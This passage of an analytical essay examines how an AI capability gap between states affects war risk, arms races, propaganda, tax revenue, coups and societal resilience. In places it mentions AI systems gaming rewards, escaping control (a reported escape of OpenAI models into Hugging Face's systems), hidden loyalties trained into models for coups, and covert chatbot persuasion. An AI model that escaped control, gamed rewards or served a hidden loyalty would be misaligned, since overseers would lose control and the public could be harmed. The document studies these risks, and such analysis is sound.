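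A weaker state could use the same approach on a smaller scale. It would have to counter new weapons designed with better AI than its own, so it would probably need help from an ally or access to good open-weight models. It would also need time, and it might not have enough if power shifted very fast.

### Could a leading state make its promises believable?

The remaining option is to attack the commitment problem directly. Patell and Guest model a promise of restraint as a game in which an aggressive leader would gain *V* from domination but lose *m* by breaking its promise. The leader keeps its promise only if

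*V* ≤ *m*.

In the worked example, the rising state gains 130 in the second year by taking 280 instead of the promised 150, so it would keep its promise only if breaking it meant losing at least 130. A damaged reputation would rarely lead to so large a loss, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation at all.

Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't make a state's promise of peace more credible either. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive war, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its promise later.

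A more promising idea is to put something valuable in escrow, with someone else holding it as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. However, chips that seem valuable today might be worth little compared with what a dominant state could gain, and that state might be able to take them back by force.

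The United States could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, rather than just face penalties for doing so, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, developers might build AI that refused to help design weapons for a first strike, even if the government asked. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that worked only on civilian science might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

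Other proposals would restrict the weapons themselves. An "active shield" could be designed to fire only after an enemy attacks, or to shut down if it crosses a certain border. Detecting a border crossing is fairly simple, but either side could deceive a weapon that has to determine who started a war.

Patell and Guest also consider a system that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that mechanism in 2025. But its target was Iran, which was much weaker than the countries that designed the mechanism. A penalty for the strongest state would be far harder to enforce, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that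 the United States would accept one today.

Simpler steps could still help if rivals are unsure about the danger. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and officials could keep talking to their foreign counterparts. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined probability is 12.5%. If being destroyed is ten times as bad as fighting a preventive war, the expected harm from waiting is 1.25 times the harm from war, so the rival should fight. If better assurances cut the last probability to 25%, that ratio falls to about 0.6, and waiting becomes the better choice. The assurances might not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

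These calculations apply to a rival that could start a costly war. Patell and Guest argue that restraint is worthwhile for the United States because it would make a war with a peer or near-peer less likely. Unlike China, Bolivia could not threaten such a war, so Washington would have little reason to put chips in escrow to reassure Bolivians. Weaker states might still benefit from measures meant for China. For example, a weapon that can't fire first at anyone would not threaten Bolivia either.

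## Whether an arms race makes the weaker side safer

A state that can't rely on a stronger rival's promises may try to catch up instead. If the rival speeds up in response, the two are in an arms race, in which each builds military power faster than it otherwise would because of what the other is building. An air force isn't in an arms race if it is only replacing thirty-year-old jets on schedule. OpenAI and Google are competing commercially, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. AI makes these activities harder to distinguish from an arms race, because a model built to win customers can later help an army choose targets, as Claude did in Iran.

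Racing has made some weaker states safer. The Soviet Union was far weaker than the United States in 1945, but its crash programme to build an atomic bomb ended the American monopoly in four years. It could then deter an attack without matching the American arsenal. Germany did much worse when it began to challenge the British navy in 1898. In 1909, British ministers who had meant to order four large warships ordered eight. Britain also settled its old disputes with France and Russia, and in 1914 Germany was at war with all three. A weaker side seems to gain most from racing if it can stop at a level that is good enough to keep it safe. Nobody has found such a level for AI, because a model that can protect a network this year may be inadequate next year.

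It is unclear how far the United States and China are racing. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and find that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. American policy has been inconsistent. The United States let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but tightened its chip controls just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was racing, they might feel they had to race too.

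### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. With no higher authority to protect them, states arm for their own safety. This makes other states less safe, so those states arm too. All of them can end up spending more and feeling less secure, even if none wanted to attack.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is useful only for defence, but a tank division can defend a border or invade across it. AI is more like the tanks, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its neighbour's. In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps adds that AI is harder to observe than missiles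 because the progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military AI recognisable by having a "cartel" of leading states and companies require that it use distinct hardware or carry watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. But a neighbour would still have to trust that no government was secretly using civilian models for military work.

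The security dilemma explains races between states that only want to be safe. If a state wants its neighbour's territory, the neighbour's restraint may encourage it to attack.

### When racing is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a simple game. Two countries each choose between careful development and faster, riskier development, without knowing what the other will do. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c* from misuse, AI that nobody controls, or war between great powers.

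The example below sets *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3.

| What the two countries do | Expected payoff to the first country | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Only the second accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |

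If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, since 66 beats 60 and 50 beats 34. They therefore both accelerate and get 50, although they would have got 60 by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by improving its chance of coming first, which is 16 in this example.

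If *c* is 30, a country no longer wants to race against a careful rival, because 46 is less than 60. It would still race against a racing rival, since it would face the danger either way. Its choice therefore depends on whether it trusts its rival to be careful. It should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance that its rival will be too. If *c* were 80, a 20% chance would be enough. Inspections could help to provide that trust.

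Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to race forever if the other races first. While AGI seems far away, this threat can keep both careful, provided they earn more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both race. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because a country that races first may win before the punishment does it much harm, so cooperation could break down when it matters most.

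A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage. It begins with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous technology. Repeated rounds hurt in this model but can help in the earlier one, so the results depend heavily on how the game is set up. Both models suggest that a shared danger makes restraint easier. But the cooperation Root has in mind would support non-proliferation, so it might protect weaker states from a disaster while keeping them from getting AGI.

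The 2025 model treats the two countries as equals, but most weaker states are not equal to the leaders. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of being first if it races and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Racing would gain it only 0.8, while a race between other countries would expose it to the full danger. Such a country has more to gain from making second place less bad. *B* could rise because AI spread quickly or because countries prepared to lose, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend. If it rose from 20 to 60, the leaders' gain from racing would fall from 16 to 8, and with *c* at 10, neither leader would want to race against a careful rival.

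### Three dangers of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country could race and lose. At most one country can win, and trying to win may provoke a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

A race could also start a war. It would raise fears of a shift in power, bring AI into armed forces faster, and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a nuclear state that was falling behind might be especially tempted to automate its decisions about when to launch nuclear weapons. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes so many advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

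A third danger of an AI arms race, which earlier arms races did not carry, is that people could lose control of the AI. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system may find unintended ways to get the reward, and developers often can't tell why it behaves well. A race would leave less time and money for solving these problems, and the least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one making this mistake would be about 40%.

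A country that stays out of an AI arms race can't lose it and may avoid becoming a target in a war between the racers. But an AI that escaped human control would threaten that country's people as much as anyone else's.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps worries most about a long period of uncertainty, so she thinks a faster race might be safer because states would have less time to misjudge each other. She argues that deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Her argument assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, so it does not support a secret race.

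Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that speed makes developers careless. He wrote in 2025 that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", like the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated military systems could react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalated out of control before any human understood it.

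Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, states have less to gain by shortening it. They would also have less time to prepare, and Brundage notes that it took the Cuban missile crisis to get the superpowers to set up a hotline.

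A race is also unlikely to be both fast and open, because companies and governments that fear being overtaken have more reason to hide what they know. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. This is the kind of failure Brundage warned about, although it is unclear how much competition contributed to it.

Greater clarity about the gap in capabilities might not help a weaker state. A stronger state that knew exactly how far ahead it was could better judge which demands it would get away with. If it was unsure, it might hold back.

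### If second place is permanent

People who favour racing can reply that these dangers are worth accepting if falling behind is irreversible, since an economic lead can compound until followers can't catch up. The RAND model leaves this out because it assumes that *B* is positive, so even the loser gains something from AGI. Someone who expects the winner to conquer or ruin the loser would put *B* far below zero. If *B* were −200, the gain from racing would rise from 16 to 60, which is more than either value of *c* in the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to spend more time on safety.

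But the rival can make the same calculation. If both accelerate, each again has an even chance of winning, and both face more danger. A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to use the extra time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

Losing control of AI could be irreversible too. Suppose a country counts that outcome as a loss of 1,000. If racing adds five percentage points to the risk, *c* is 50, and with *B* at −200 racing is still the best choice. If it adds ten points, *c* is 100, and the country should hold back as long as its rival does. Nobody can estimate the added risk that precisely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

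The case for racing is stronger if the rival is already racing, because in the RAND model one country's restraint would then no longer reduce the danger. The model assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that *c* is 10 with one racer and 30 with two. If *B* is 20, a country facing a racing rival does better by staying careful (34) than by racing (30). If *B* is −200, it does better by racing (−80) than by staying careful (−120).

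The argument therefore works best for a country that is nearly level with a rival that is already racing and has good reason to think that losing would be disastrous. The United States or China might one day be in that position. Peru could be just as afraid of the winner, but its joining the race would hardly change who won.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China announced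 a new AI dialogue after President Trump's visit in May 2026, and the American side at first confirmed the dialogue only informally.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China made written commitments. According to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by the end of November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which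 incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions a plan to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some guardrails, but gave no details.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement might not change much anyway, since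 officers were also involved in the American strikes on Iran, including the one that destroyed the school at Minab.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still prevent a war, for instance if an American company lost control of an AI agent and China mistook the agent's actions for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue and says China has not yet published a clear agenda for it.

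Other countries will have to live with what the United States and China decide. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues their dialogue needs to address. If Washington persuaded Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, powerful hacking tools might spread more slowly. But dependent states would lose their supply of new models that no foreign government can switch off.

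## What an AI gap does to stability inside countries

A country can avoid war and still lose the ability to govern itself, because its politics break down or its rulers stop answering to its people. An AI gap could do this to both weaker and leading states. The pressure on the weaker state comes mainly from abroad, while in the leading state it comes from rulers who may no longer need the public's cooperation.

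### Foreign propaganda

James Fearon doubts that AGI will defeat nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he worries more about what he calls mass subversion, meaning influence campaigns that spread distrust until a society can no longer act together, even to deal with the effects of AI. He thinks such campaigns would probably make people trust each other less and disagree more, and finds it fanciful that anyone could make most of a population believe whatever they liked. Small groups could run these campaigns too, so an attacker doesn't need a lead in AI. The leading states are also targets. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China.

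AI models have changed people's political opinions in experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the team questioned some participants again a month later, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

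Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point. Training a small open-weight model specifically to persuade raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A weak state could therefore produce propaganda almost as persuasive as a strong one's, at least with the models of 2025. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

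In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could move people to act as well as change their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short chat with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures. A foreign campaign might therefore achieve more by stirring up people who are already angry than by changing anyone's mind, which fits Fearon's expectation of division.

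Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a model that was trying to persuade them. To test something closer to ordinary life, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

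The stealthy chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up a basic income, and four in ten of its users never saw it mention one, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Its users also rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less keen to keep using it.

This is fairly reassuring for a country whose people rely on a foreign chatbot. Suppose a third of voters in a referendum used one with a hidden instruction, and 1% of them switched sides. The margin would change by two-thirds of a percentage point, enough to decide only a very close vote. A determined company could sway more people, since the chatbot in the experiment was deliberately restrained and had no special training in persuasion, but a less restrained chatbot would be easier to notice. In May 2025 the American chatbot Grok began mentioning a supposed "white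 genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could watch for subtler changes by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions, which even a small state could afford.

Real influence campaigns have so far used AI mostly to save work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also forged documents and passed them off as leaks, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly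 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but these got few likes, views or replies.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), stories planted in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. In the most successful case, the Russians said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. AI did little of this work, as the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking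 credit for things they had not done.

In August, OpenAI had described another elaborate Russian campaign, built around an index of countries' "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign also seems to have reached few people. These findings cover only operators who used OpenAI's service and got caught. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could have avoided this kind of detection.

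### Lost income and taxes

A foreign AI supplier could take much of a country's income without meaning any harm. Tom Davidson suggests in his Forethought essay that a single supplier might charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade, and that competition between suppliers would prevent this.

The customer's government would lose tax revenue too, because governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that states will depend increasingly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, company taxes provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state that depends on foreign AI would also struggle to tax a developer in California.

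Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and pays 35% of that, or $17,500, in tax. The employer then replaces the worker with AI and pays 25% tax on the extra profit. For simplicity, suppose also that the worker finds no other job, running the AI costs almost nothing, and a foreign supplier pays no local tax.

| Who supplies the AI | Price of the AI | Tax from the employer | Tax from the supplier | Revenue lost |
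|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing foreign companies | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $7,500 |
| One foreign company | $45,000 | $1,250 | $0 | $16,250 |
| One domestic company | $45,000 | $1,250 | $11,250 | $5,000 |

The government loses most when a foreign monopoly supplies the AI, and it may also have to support unemployed workers. It could tax the foreign service directly, but the supplier's government might retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

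A sudden loss of income is more dangerous for poor countries. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries and estimated that a drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Other economists have disputed the study's use of rainfall data, and losing jobs to AI over a decade would be quite different from losing income to a drought.

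### Rulers who need a foreign supplier

A government that ran its tax office, police and intelligence service on a closed American model would depend partly on Washington to stay in power. Washington could cut off access as suddenly as it did in June 2026.

The Afghan army's collapse in August 2021 shows how badly this sort of dependence can end. The army needed American contractors to maintain its aircraft, and the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction later named the withdrawal of American troops and contractors as the most important reason for the collapse.

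Foreign support can also keep an unpopular ruler in office. When officers overthrew Gabon's president, Léon M'ba, in February 1964, French troops put him back in power. A ruler who got surveillance and security from a foreign AI supplier could stay in power without the public's support, but would need to keep the supplier's.

### Emergency powers

A stronger rival gives a government a reason, or an excuse, to limit freedom at home. Ukraine declared martial law when Russia invaded in 2022, and it postponed the elections due in 2024. Few Ukrainians objected, since the danger was obvious. But in July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence, and the government defended this as a way to remove Russian influence. Parliament reversed the decision within nine days, after street protests and pressure from the European Union.

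Foreign propaganda is harder for the public to judge than an invasion. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court cancelled a presidential election between its two rounds. Intelligence services had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who won the first round, and suspected that Russia was behind it. The court protected the election if they were right, but did more damage to it than Russia had if they exaggerated. Better AI will make claims of foreign manipulation more believable, true or not. Some of the campaigns OpenAI exposed reached very few people, so a government should need strong evidence before claiming that AI propaganda decided a vote.

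### Why rulers have needed their people

Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won the AI race could stay stable internally. One reason for doubt is the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory of where political rights come from. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers constantly needed soldiers and money because they fought so many wars. They took some of this by force, but their subjects resisted, so rulers also had to bargain. In return for taxes and military service, people gained courts, parliaments and eventually a say in government. Near the end of the First World War, for example, the British parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate.

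Technology helped determine how many soldiers rulers needed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that weapons able to strike accurately from a distance later made such armies less useful. In separate work, Scheve and Stasavage found that states which raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than other states. This suggests that ordinary people gained bargaining power when armies needed them, and might lose some if machines did the fighting.

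Being needed has not always brought people rights, however, because people can bargain only if they are able to refuse. The Soviet Union and North Korea built enormous armies without giving their soldiers a real vote. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce across the continent. English peasants gradually gained their freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later forced their peasants into serfdom.

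Rights can also survive after the need for soldiers has gone. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept their votes. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. But both countries still needed workers and taxpayers.

### If AI does the work

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI could remove these remaining needs, and compares the result to states that live off oil. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated people with good transport pay more tax, and partly because unhappy people can vote them out or rebel. An oil state has less need for taxpayers. If AI also replaced its soldiers, police and officials, its rulers might have less to fear from a rebellion.

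Oil states vary widely in how much their people benefit from the money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president controlled the money, infant deaths started at 263 and fell only to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that links Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. They doubt that such fear would protect people in an AI-run autocracy, because surveillance could expose rebels early and armed drones could defeat them.

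Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Their argument is therefore less alarming for an established democracy such as the United States than for China. Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

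Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They pay little tax on wages and armies don't recruit them, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions. One reason is that pensioners vote. People the economy no longer needs can evidently do quite well as long as they can still remove their government.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that votes would keep this power. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. If AI replaced them, more of that money would go to the companies that owned the AI. Those companies could spend some of it lobbying for laws that let them replace more people. Nobody would have to plan this or break any law. Even brutal governments have relied on human cooperation and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state run largely by AI might not face this limit.

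*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this account leaves out most of the ways people might fight back. The account includes the feedback that would make people weaker, but not the protests and political movements that might stop the process. People also respond to what they expect, so a backlash could begin long before AI was able to replace most workers. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline that nobody resists, but it is less reassuring about stability, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict. Resistance may also work only for a limited time, since strikes depend on employers still needing the strikers.

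### Coups with fewer accomplices

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, claiming to defend the country against North Korean communists. He sent soldiers to the parliament building, but many of them were reluctant to use force. Within hours, legislators got inside and voted to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could replace the human accomplices that a coup would otherwise need. A head of state could demand military AI that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the government might later put that model in charge of weapons. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a seizure of power. In the collection by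 Kreps and colleagues, Fearon cites the report when he argues against racing to acquire god-like AI. He thinks no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

The plotters would still need weapons that machines could operate without human help, and no army has yet handed most of its force to AI. Generals have good reason to resist a system that could be used against them. A hidden loyalty in the AI would have to survive testing by outsiders, who could use rival companies' models to look for it. Rich democracies have been very stable, and Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 none collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But those democracies all had human soldiers, so their record is weaker evidence about a country whose army no longer needs them.

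### Does unrest at home lead to war abroad?

Leaders in trouble sometimes seem to start a war to unite the public behind them, which political scientists call diversionary war. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three days after police broke up a large protest. Cheering crowds filled the main square in Buenos Aires. But the generals had begun planning the invasion months earlier and did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. Argentina lost the war, and the generals' leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, resigned within days.

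Even winning a war may not help a leader for long. President George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89% after the Gulf War, but he lost re-election twenty months later.

Larger studies find no simple pattern. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) examined 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found no consistent link between leaders' political troubles and their disputes abroad. This may be because rivals see that a leader wants a distraction and avoid giving him a pretext. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders who fear a coup or a revolt, after which they might be jailed or killed, are more likely to start a conflict than those who expect to retire safely.

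Trouble at home can also make a government more willing to compromise. Taylor Fravel (2005) found that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually when it faced internal threats, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959, and wanted its neighbours' help in restoring control.

A dependent state weakened by unrest is probably more likely to be attacked than to attack a much stronger rival. For example, Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, after Iran's revolution had removed many of its army's officers. An unstable dependent state might still start a conflict with a neighbour as weak as itself.

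In the leading state, rulers protected by machines that reliably obey them would have less to fear from a revolt, so they would have less need of a war to distract the public. But they would also have less reason to avoid a war they might lose, because a defeat would be less likely to bring them down. Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed his defeat in 1991 and stayed in power for another twelve years.

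## What makes a society hard to subdue

Societal resilience is a society's ability to keep functioning and governing itself under attack or pressure. Occupiers so far have needed local people to drive trains, pay taxes and obey officials, which has given weak societies some protection even after their armies lost. An occupier with reliable machines would need far less cooperation, as would a domestic ruler with them.

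Resilience is a form of deterrence by denial because it reduces what an attacker can gain. Military defence is meant to stop an attack, and deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. If a hospital has a generator and a month's fuel, bombing the local power station will no longer close it. An attacker that knows this has less reason to bomb the power station.

An occupier's yearly gain from a conquered country could be written as

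*V*(1 − *kr*) − *H*,

where *V* is what the country would yield if everyone cooperated, *k* is the share of this that depends on local people, *r* is the share of their cooperation that they withhold, and *H* is the cost of holding the country. Suppose *V* is 100, *k* is 0.8 and *H* is 50. If people withhold a quarter of their cooperation, the occupier gains 30 a year. If they withhold three-quarters, it loses 10, and an attacker that only wanted wealth would do better to stay at home.

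People under occupation can't always withhold their labor. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that ruthless occupiers can profit from modern industrial societies. Germany took roughly a third of France's national income during the Second World War, largely because French people who refused to work risked hunger or arrest.

### How weaker sides have won wars

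France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 troops and still lost, and the United States later failed in Vietnam with half a million. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, traced these defeats to unequal stakes. The Vietnamese were fighting for survival, but they could never have invaded France or the United States, where the war competed with the government's other priorities. A weaker side can therefore win without destroying the stronger army if casualties, conscription and taxes turn enough people in the stronger country against the war. French forces broke the Algerian rebels' network in Algiers, but their use of torture helped create opposition in France, which gave up the war within four years.

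Dictatorships can suppress this kind of opposition. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But Mack argued that long wars also divide a dictatorship's elite. In Portugal, officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew the government in April 1974, and the colonies became independent.

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) argues that strategy explains the outcomes of unequal wars better than the stakes do. It measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because that side usually had other commitments. In the wars from 1800 to 1998 where the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage, the weaker side won nearly 30% of the time.

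Ivan Arreguín-Toft called a strategy direct if it aimed at the enemy's armed forces and indirect if it aimed at the enemy's will, as guerrilla war and the bombing of civilians do. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted almost five years on average, compared with under three when the approaches matched. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of his book, gives the results by half-century.

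| Period | Wars the weaker side won | Wars in which the approaches differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Both columns rise, but strategy can't explain most of the increase in the weaker side's wins. If the weaker side had always won 24% of wars in which both sides used the same approach and 63% of the others, its overall share of wins would have risen only from about 26% to 33%. Nationalism and weapons from the Soviet Union and China probably explain much of the remaining increase. A weak state today can't count on a superpower to arm it.

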